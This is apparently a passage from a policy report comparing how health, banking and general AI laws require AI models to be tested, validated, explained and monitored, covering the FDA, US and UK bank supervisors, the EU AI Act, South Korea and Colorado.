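The certification is also voluntary, and a hospital can apply without being accredited, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. It is therefore much weaker than a testing rule in the accreditation standards, which would be very hard to refuse because many hospitals use Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. A voluntary certificate will probably attract large systems that already test their models. An independent hospital without the staff to test its models is unlikely to pay for certification.

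The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which lets sites share the work of monitoring imaging AI. It collects the AI's outputs from participating sites, along with information from the radiologists' reports. Each site can see how often the two agree and compare its rate with those of other sites. A small hospital could learn this way that its disagreement rate is unusual, which it could not discover from its own data alone.

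But the AI and a radiologist can agree and both be wrong, especially if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first. Suppose a model misses ten brain bleeds and radiologists catch nine of them. The registry then records nine disagreements. If the radiologists come to trust the model and catch only five, the registry records five, so the model appears to have improved while more patients go undiagnosed. Participating sites would need later scans or diagnoses to detect this.

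In August 2026, the patient-safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors, giving hospitals a new place to report individual failures (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Like the FDA's database, the network may reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are.

Professional guidance can have more force for lawyers because it interprets duties they already have. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can and cannot do, but need not become experts in the technology. How much of the tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts may not need to review every contract by hand if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller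 set of contracts and found them accurate.

This approach uses validation instead of explanation. The opinion does not specify how large the smaller set should be. If a lawyer checks 20 contracts and finds no mistakes, the tool could still get as many as one contract in seven wrong. Checking 300 and finding no mistakes would lower that limit to one in 100, if the remaining contracts are of the same kind.

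## What health and banking regulators require

The American Bar Association lets each lawyer decide how many contracts to check. Health and banking regulators go into more detail about who should test a model, what counts as a pass and when to test again, but much of what they publish isn't law. Statutes and regulations are binding on companies. Guidance describes what an agency considers good practice, and a company can usually meet the underlying law in another way. Drafts and proposals are not binding.

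### Changing a cleared device

A device maker normally needs a new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains a sepsis alert every year could therefore need a new review each time. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes what a plan should contain. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

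Suppose the vendor of a sepsis alert like Bayesian Health's writes such a plan. It has three parts:

1. **The changes.** The vendor will retrain the model on newer records, using the same 115 inputs. It may also adjust the alert threshold for each hospital between two stated limits.
2. **The method.** The vendor states where the new records will come from, how it will keep test records out of training, and what a new version must achieve. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the share of sepsis cases flagged must lie entirely above 75%, and at least 88% of visits without sepsis must have no flag. The plan also covers how hospitals will hear about the update.
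3. **The impact.** The vendor assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined. A retrained model and a lower threshold might each be acceptable but together produce too many false alarms.

The vendor retrains the model and tests it on 400 visits with sepsis. The model flags 328 of them, or 82%, with a confidence interval of 78% to 85%, so it passes the first test. But it leaves only 86% of the visits without sepsis unflagged, so it fails the second, and the vendor can't release this version under the plan. If a later version passes both tests, the vendor can release it without asking the FDA again. A good plan would require fresh test records for each attempt, because a vendor that repeatedly retests on the same 400 visits may eventually pass by luck.

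In an ordinary review, the FDA can clear a product that missed a target, because reviewers can weigh the rest of the evidence. It did this with Bayesian Health's alert, which had missed its target for detecting sepsis. But nobody at the agency weighs the results of an update made under a plan, so the plan's pass marks have to be strict enough by themselves.

The plan covers only the changes it describes. Using the alert in children would change the device's intended use, which a plan generally can't do. The plan might have covered adding doctors' notes as an input if the vendor had included that change and a suitable test for it. Since the vendor didn't, it has to decide whether the change is significant enough to need a new submission. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA widened the guidance from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general, but changed little about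 which modifications are suitable.

Plans are voluntary, but an authorized plan becomes part of the device's authorization, and a vendor that departs from it can break the law. A plan protects a hospital much less if its patients differ from those in the vendor's test. The vendor chooses the test records within the plan's limits, and the process does not require a hospital to repeat the test on its own wards. A hospital buying the alert should ask for the plan's pass marks and the results of every update.

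### Measuring performance after sale

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices. It recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients and, for some devices, explain how they will monitor performance after sale. The draft also includes a sample model card for a device's public summary, so devices could have public model cards even though ONC is abolishing them for health record software. But the recommendations would not be binding even if the FDA made them final, and a company could give the same information in another form.

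The agency's work on monitoring is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which data to collect, what should trigger a response and how clinicians' behavior affects the results. The comment period closed in December 2025. The request imposed no requirements, and its questions are hard to answer, particularly when clinicians act on an alert and prevent the event it predicted, because a correct alert can then look like a false alarm.

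The binding requirements are narrower. The FDA can order further study of some higher-risk devices, and manufacturers must report certain incidents, though a gradual decline in accuracy can easily go unreported.

### Software outside device review

Some software that advises doctors never reaches the FDA. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

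- It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

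A tool that suggests three antibiotics and links each one to a published guideline could meet all four conditions, because a doctor can read the guideline. A program that looks for tumors on a scan fails the first condition, however clearly its results are explained. Sepsis alerts are harder to classify because they use ordinary record data, but the FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

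The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026 and now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law has not changed, and guidance is easier to reverse than a statute.

Under the fourth condition, the law assumes that the FDA doesn't need to review a product if a doctor can check its reasoning. This makes sense for the antibiotic tool, whose source the doctor can read. The doctor's check is a weaker safeguard if "basis" means a list of factors that supposedly influenced a complex model. Such a list may not reflect how the model produced its output, and explanations did not stop clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial from following a biased model. Hospitals have more reason to test exempt software they buy, since the FDA has not reviewed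 any test by the vendor.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has taken a more experimental approach. Its AI Airlock, launched in 2024, lets companies and regulators work together on products that are hard to assess under existing rules. The first group included a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI in hospitals and looks for drift. A second round, announced in 2025, included software for taking clinical notes.

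To write an FDA change plan, a vendor must already know which test a new version has to pass. For a tool that writes radiology summaries, the right test isn't obvious. A summary can omit a finding, invent one or describe a correct finding with too much certainty, and some of these mistakes do more harm than others. The regulator that runs the Airlock can use it to find out which tests are practical before writing requirements.

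Taking part does not authorize a product for sale, and the lessons from a few volunteers may not apply to companies that avoid scrutiny. Since June 2025, regulations that aren't specific to AI have required manufacturers selling medical devices in Great Britain to collect and assess data on how their devices perform in use, rather than just wait for hospitals to report faults. But the regulations don't set an acceptable error rate for a sepsis alert or a radiology summary.

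### Model-risk guidance for US banks

American bank regulators have relied on continuing tests for longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank using a model to predict loan defaults had to show that the design was sound, with sensible inputs and data from suitable borrowers. Experts who had not built the model had to challenge it, and they needed enough authority to get it changed. The bank also had to keep monitoring the model as its customers and the economy changed.

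The fourth element was outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases, so the bank would need to investigate if it saw 260. But defaults are not independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. The experts would have to find out whether the model's estimates of the borrowers' risk were wrong or whether it had only failed to predict a recession.

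On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the new approach "risk-based", meaning banks should put more effort into models that matter more. The table compares the two versions, drawing partly on a comparison by the consulting firm Management Solutions.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
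| Banks | All supervised banks, with no size threshold | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without an underlying theory are excluded |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes much of the earlier method, including design checks, independent challenge, outcomes analysis and monitoring. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider restricting its use. For a model that matters little, the bank may only need to monitor it and check that it hasn't become important.

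The new text also accepts that, when a model is opaque, examining the theory behind it may be less practical than measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models. Comparison is often the better test, because both models' predictions can be checked against later defaults, while a measure of interpretability may give little indication of whether either model is right.

The Federal Reserve text advises banks to validate the products they buy and to understand each product's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. A bank can compare a purchased model's predictions with its own loan losses without seeing any code, but it needs some disclosure to learn whether the vendor trained the model on suitable borrowers.

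Giving banks more freedom to decide which models matter also creates work for them. In *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the consulting firm CRA expects many banks to need significant effort to quantify their exposure to each model. Banks should also be able to defend their reasons for reducing controls.

The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 had already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore cannot object to a missing test by itself, but can object once the bank has made loans using the untested model and lost money as a result.

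### Generative AI after the April guidance

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as starting a payment). For example, it covers a model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that writes the loan officer's memo about them. For the memo tool, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA still described the request as planned on 9 July, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. They asked similar questions in 2021 in the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

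FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from an open-source finance group, argues that the exclusion is not a retreat, because the request gives banks a chance to shape what comes next. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the risks themselves in the meantime. The second view has held up better, since banks have kept using these tools while the request was pending.

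In June, Reuters reported that bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general and doesn't refer to machines that surpass people.

The framework has 16 components, including testing, vendor risk, human oversight and performance monitoring. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This advice fills a gap in the April guidance, which excludes many rule-based systems from its definition of a model. Michigan's unemployment software, which also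 followed simple rules, falsely accused thousands of people of fraud.

The framework also suggests adapting validation to models whose answers vary or that vendors keep updating. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that uses a tool to draft loan memos, for example, might check a random sample of the memos for ordinary mistakes and search separately for invented income figures. But the framework applies only to the OCC's examiners and sets no enforceable standards, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do.

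Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published a similar document in September. It contains questions, document lists and risk tiers, and examiners can choose whether to use it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them well below the federal guidance's $30 billion threshold, so the playbook may reach more banks than the guidance does.

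Federal agencies also proposed new guidance on managing vendors and other third parties (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 11 September 2026). The proposal had no immediate effect.

Some state and federal officials are pressing for stronger supervision. Federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

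### International approaches to explanation

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, examined how model-risk rules deal with opaque models in its 2025 paper *Managing explanations*. Many of these rules never mention explainability, but regulators still expect a bank to justify a model's design, which is hard if nobody can follow the model. The paper casts doubt on post-hoc explanation methods as a solution, because their results can be inaccurate or unstable.

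The paper suggests that regulators could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards such as closer monitoring, better data controls and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could restrict opaque models to certain uses or set a minimum for the capital figure they produce. A minimum limits the damage from an error without requiring anyone to explain it, but it would not help a refused borrower, who needs to know whether the decision was right. The paper's advice to regulators is not binding.

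The Bank of England's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The Bank expects banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital to classify their models by importance and complexity, validate them independently, restrict the use of models with serious weaknesses, and make a named senior manager responsible. It supervises firms against the statement, although the statement is not itself a rule. Unlike the new US guidance, SS1/23 counts methods with qualitative outputs as models, so it can cover some language models.

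The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed separate guidelines for AI in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger testing, monitoring and human oversight. The authority proposed a 12-month transition after it issues the final text.

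Singapore's proposal would require a bank to list the memo tool, rate it and choose tests that match the rating. A US bank would decide for itself whether to do so, though an OCC examiner might ask about it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires lenders to explain credit refusals, however well they have tested their models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the law has no exception for complex models.

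The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways of choosing the reasons, which both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses applicants who only just passed, and the other uses all applicants. Suppose a lender's scorecard has a pass mark of 85, and an applicant scores 45:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
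|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Card balances | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 22 |

The applicant lost the most points on card balances (20) when compared with people who barely passed, and on payment record (also 20) when compared with all applicants. Either method is acceptable, so even a scorecard doesn't have a single correct main reason, though anyone can check the points behind each reason.

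A model made of 300 decision trees does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender may use SHAP values instead. These also depend on a comparison group, and they can lead the lender to name factors whose improvement would not help the applicant. To check for this, the lender can change the named factors, separately and together, and run the model again. Even after this check, the lender may be able to justify more than one set of reasons.

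Testing cannot replace the notices that give applicants reasons for a refusal. Suppose a credit file wrongly contains another person's missed payment. A model trained on thousands of files may predict defaults very well despite a few such mistakes, so the bank's tests would not reveal a problem. Outcomes analysis is also unlikely to find the mistake, because the bank never sees whether someone it refused would have repaid. The applicant, however, can recognize it when the notice gives missed payments as a reason.

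Giving applicants reasons for a decision doesn't replace testing the model either. An applicant can spot an error in their own file, but only the lender, or someone else with access to its data, can tell whether the model overestimates the risk of thousands of similar people.

### How the two sectors divide the work

In health, the vendor does most of the required testing, and the FDA reviews that testing before sale. Banking regulators expect an institution to test any model it uses, including one it bought, and examiners look at the results later. The table compares the main regimes.

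| | FDA-authorized AI device | Non-generative model at a large US bank | Generative AI at a US national bank | Model at a UK bank covered by SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, with guidance on details | Guidance | Suggestions for examiners | Supervisory expectations |
| Who tests | Vendor | Bank, with independent challenge | Bank, with independence matched to the risk | Independent validators |
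| How often | Before sale and before significant changes | Usually before use, then according to importance | No fixed interval | According to the model's importance |
| What prompts a new test | A change to the device | Poor results, or a change in the model or its use | A material change | A material change or worsening performance |
| Who can stop use | Hospital or vendor; the FDA can order a recall for serious danger | Bank; regulators in cases of illegal or unsafe practice | Bank; regulators in the same cases | Bank, or its supervisor |

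The banking approach better fits the evidence on local differences. The second version of Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, and the vendor could not have set both through its own test. Professional accreditors recommend local validation, but no general FDA rule requires a hospital to do it. The health approach is stronger before a product goes on sale, because a vendor cannot legally market a device that needs authorization without getting it. A US bank, by contrast, can start using an untested credit model and face criticism only if the consequences are unsafe or illegal.

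Language models can fall outside the strongest part of each regulatory system. A hospital tool that only summarizes a record for a discharge letter probably falls outside device review, and a bank tool that summarizes an applicant's file falls outside the April guidance. The hospital and the bank remain responsible for what they do with the summary, but neither the FDA's device process nor the April guidance specifies how many summaries to check first.

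## What general AI laws require

Sector regulators write separate rules for sepsis alerts and credit scores. A general AI law puts both under one set of duties. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires vendors to test high-risk models and disclose information about them. But in July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, so the Act gives little help to a bank that buys a credit-scoring model today.

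### A credit-scoring model under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges interpret the law. A law firm's own research tool is not on the list. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk under Annex I instead, because EU product law already requires an outside body to assess them.

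Suppose a software company sells a bank a credit model made of 300 decision trees. The Act calls the company the provider and the bank the deployer. (A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.) The company's main duties before the sale are these:

- Article 9, risk management: the company identifies foreseeable risks, such as refusing one ethnic group too often, and reduces them. It tests the model against measures and thresholds set in advance, and keeps the process going for as long as the model is in use.
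- Article 11, technical documents: the company keeps a file for regulators on the model's design, data and test results.
- Article 13, instructions: the bank receives the model's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- Article 14, human oversight: the design must let a loan officer understand the model's limits, disregard a score and stop the system.
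- Article 15, accuracy: the model must reach an "appropriate" level, which the instructions have to state.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a credit model. The company chooses the measures and thresholds and, under Article 43, decides whether the model meets them.

The bank's duties are lighter. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the model as the instructions describe. According to the text of Article 26 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a bank satisfies the monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in EU financial law. Deployers must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, while banks keep them with their other financial records, according to RTR, an Austrian regulator. Article 27 requires the bank to assess how the model could affect people's fundamental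 rights. Neither article expressly requires the bank to test the model on its own past borrowers, though a financial supervisor may expect it to.

After the sale, Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyze data on the model's performance. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. For a credit model, the most likely serious incident is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. A slow loss of accuracy would not normally count, so the company would have to find it through its own monitoring.

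If the bank uses the score to refuse a loan, the applicant can ask it for an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the bank must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions by a loan officer who relied on the score, unlike the EU data protection right that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It also covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient could not use it to ask about a sepsis alert that is high-risk solely as a medical device.

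### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have started. The table gives the new dates for the credit model.

| Duty | Articles | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | 4 | Already applies |
| Risk management, technical documents, instructions, human oversight, accuracy | 9, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 2 December 2027 |
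| The bank's oversight, monitoring, logs and impact assessment | 26, 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| The vendor's monitoring and incident reports | 72, 73 | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation for the applicant | 86 | Formally 2 August 2026 |

For medical devices, the duties in the second and third rows that apply to them start on 2 August 2028.

The provisions in the last two rows probably have little effect yet. Articles 72, 73 and 86 all concern "high-risk" systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define those systems. The articles themselves were not postponed, because the amendments delayed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and these articles are in the ninth. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant whom a bank refuses today therefore has a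 doubtful claim under Article 86 and would do better to rely on data protection law where it applies.

The exemption for older systems could last for years. If the company sells the first copy of its credit model on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For other systems, the exemption discourages vendors from changing a model's design, although drift may give them good reason to. The amendments don't specify whether retraining the same 300 trees on newer borrowers counts as a significant change in design.

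Article 4 originally required vendors and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that national enforcement in practice depends on each member state having set up its supervisory authority.

Other amendments make testing easier. A new Article 4a lets deployers as well as vendors use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when other data isn't enough. A bank could use such data to check whether the model refuses one group too often, though the article doesn't require this. Changes to Article 60 let developers of AI medical devices test them in real conditions before sale, subject to the existing rules on such tests.

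### What "sufficiently transparent" could mean

*Article 13*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Nobody can describe how 300 interacting trees behave both briefly and with complete accuracy, so the company needs to know how much transparency is sufficient.

On the strictest reading of the law, the vendor would have to sell an interpretable model instead. On a more moderate reading, it could keep the trees if it added a method for explaining their output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* takes roughly the moderate view, since it lists explanation techniques among the engineering practices that can help a vendor comply. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023), most of them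 researchers at the European Commission, rejected both readings. They argued that the draft law neither required explanation techniques nor banned black boxes, and that it relied on documentation and human oversight.

The final wording mostly supports Panigutti and colleagues. It calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and the instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". This suggests that not every system needs that ability. A bank can also interpret a score without knowing how the trees produced it, if the company reports that about 5 in 100 borrowers with that score default.

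But documents alone may not be enough, because the first paragraph of Article 13 covers how the company designs the system, and the instructions come in later paragraphs. The bank will also need an explanation to give applicants under Article 86. It could write that the model gave a low score, which decided the matter, but that would not help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organization, argues that explanations must let people effectively challenge a decision. The EU court's ruling that companies can't withhold an explanation merely by citing trade secrets concerned a different law, but it supports BEUC's approach.

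The company could satisfy most of these readings by letting the bank change an applicant's data and rerun the model. The bank could then tell the applicant that the model would have approved the loan without the missed payment. Only the strictest reading, which has the least support in the text, would still rule out the model.

### What foundation-model developers must disclose

If the company adds a language model to read applicants' bank statements, the Act also places duties on that model's developer. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Reed Smith reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

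The European Commission's *Article 53* page divides the information among three audiences. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information for companies that build on a model, and the Act's annexes (European Union, 2024) give details of the file for authorities.

| Audience | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, rules on acceptable use, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input limits, licence, and the type and origin of the data |
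| EU and national authorities, on request | The training and testing process, evaluation results, computing power and energy use |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

The list of information for authorities includes test results, but the list for companies that build products with the model does not. Those companies must still receive enough information to have a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, which seems difficult without any test results. A developer can object that particular results are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

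The public summary is meant largely for other readers. According to the European Commission's notice, its uses include helping copyright holders find out what went into a model. A hospital that wants to know whether the training data included a medical exam may not find the answer there.

The bank and the hospital are not among the three audiences unless they build a product themselves. The vendor of a high-risk product will have to pass on relevant information in the Article 13 instructions. A tool that only drafts discharge letters may not be high-risk, so its vendor could receive the developer's documents and show the hospital only the public summary.

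Developers of openly licensed models don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents if they publish the weights and details of the architecture and use, unless the EU classifies the model as posing systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary. Mozilla found no full account of the training data in any open release it examined, so this duty could noticeably increase what developers disclose.

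From December 2027, Article 25 will require more for high-risk products. The supplier of a model used in a credit-scoring system will have to agree in writing with the system's vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs. If a bank turns a general AI assistant into a credit-scoring tool, the bank will become the provider, and the original vendor will have to give it technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and made breaches punishable by fines. But the original vendor can avoid them by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will presumably add this to their terms.

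### Self-assessment, missing standards and cost

Of the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems currently need assessment by an outside body. The company that sells the credit model therefore writes its own test, sets the pass mark and grades the result. According to the 2024 Act's preamble, limiting outside assessment was suitable for an initial phase because existing certifiers had experience with product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. Financial supervisors will be able to demand a bank's documents, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers are most useful once someone suspects a problem, but a wrongful refusal of credit rarely leaves evidence of one.

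Vendors also lack technical standards for meeting the requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, on vendors' quality management, and were still developing the rest. A bank therefore has no agreed method for checking a statement that a model has an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

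EU lawmakers cited the missing standards as a reason for the delay. The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on when such support was ready, but negotiators chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them. Vendors may comply by other methods, but they would lose the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard provides.

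Small vendors complain mainly about cost. The amendments let them use a shorter form for the technical documents and a simpler quality management system, and extend some relief to medium-sized firms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The amended Article 17 allows small firms simpler procedures but requires them to keep the same rigor and protection. This is right for testing, because the number of cases needed to detect a given error rate doesn't depend on the vendor's size, but it also means that one of a small vendor's largest costs may hardly fall.

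### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU's equivalent rules. It classifies loan screening and many medical uses as "high-impact". Article 34 requires companies to manage risks, provide human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. They must also have a plan for explaining a system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. The Act explicitly allows for technical limits on explanation, whereas the EU's phrase "sufficiently transparent" leaves them to interpretation. However, a vendor may be tempted to decide that very little is feasible.

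Enforcement is mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A company that neglects its duties under Article 34 generally risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem.

Colorado has moved away from required assessments. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and it would have mandated annual impact assessments. The governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, before the law took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops both requirements and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

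Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general must adopt detailed rules on disclosure by the same date. Companies will have to provide notice before use, a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct data, and meaningful human review, and they must keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

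These rights could help an applicant whose credit file contains an error. They are much less likely to reveal that a model overestimates the risk of thousands of similar people, which the annual assessments might have shown.

### Voluntary commitments and outside audits in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws, but AI companies have made voluntary commitments to the government. In 2023, for example, leading developers promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. A company can also hire outside auditors to examine its internal controls, which is different from testing a model in a bank or hospital.

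An audit of controls examines whether a company follows suitable procedures. For example, an auditor could pick 20 recent model updates and check whether staff tested each one, someone with authority approved its release, and customers received notice. A bank testing a model would instead run it on last year's applicants and compare its scores with which loans went bad.

A developer could pass the audit with a model that works badly at a particular bank, because none of the developer's tests included that bank's borrowers. A model could also do well in the bank's test even though its developer keeps poor records and changes it without warning, so the bank's good result might be for a version that will be replaced the following week. The EU's only finished standard, like an audit of controls, covers how a vendor manages quality and not how accurate its model is.

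Audits of controls could still help deployers if developers publish the results. An auditor with access to the developer can check whether it tests each update, which a hospital cannot do itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given evaluators similar access. But a developer can abandon a voluntary commitment, and that commitment does not bind a firm that builds a letter-drafting tool on the developer's model.
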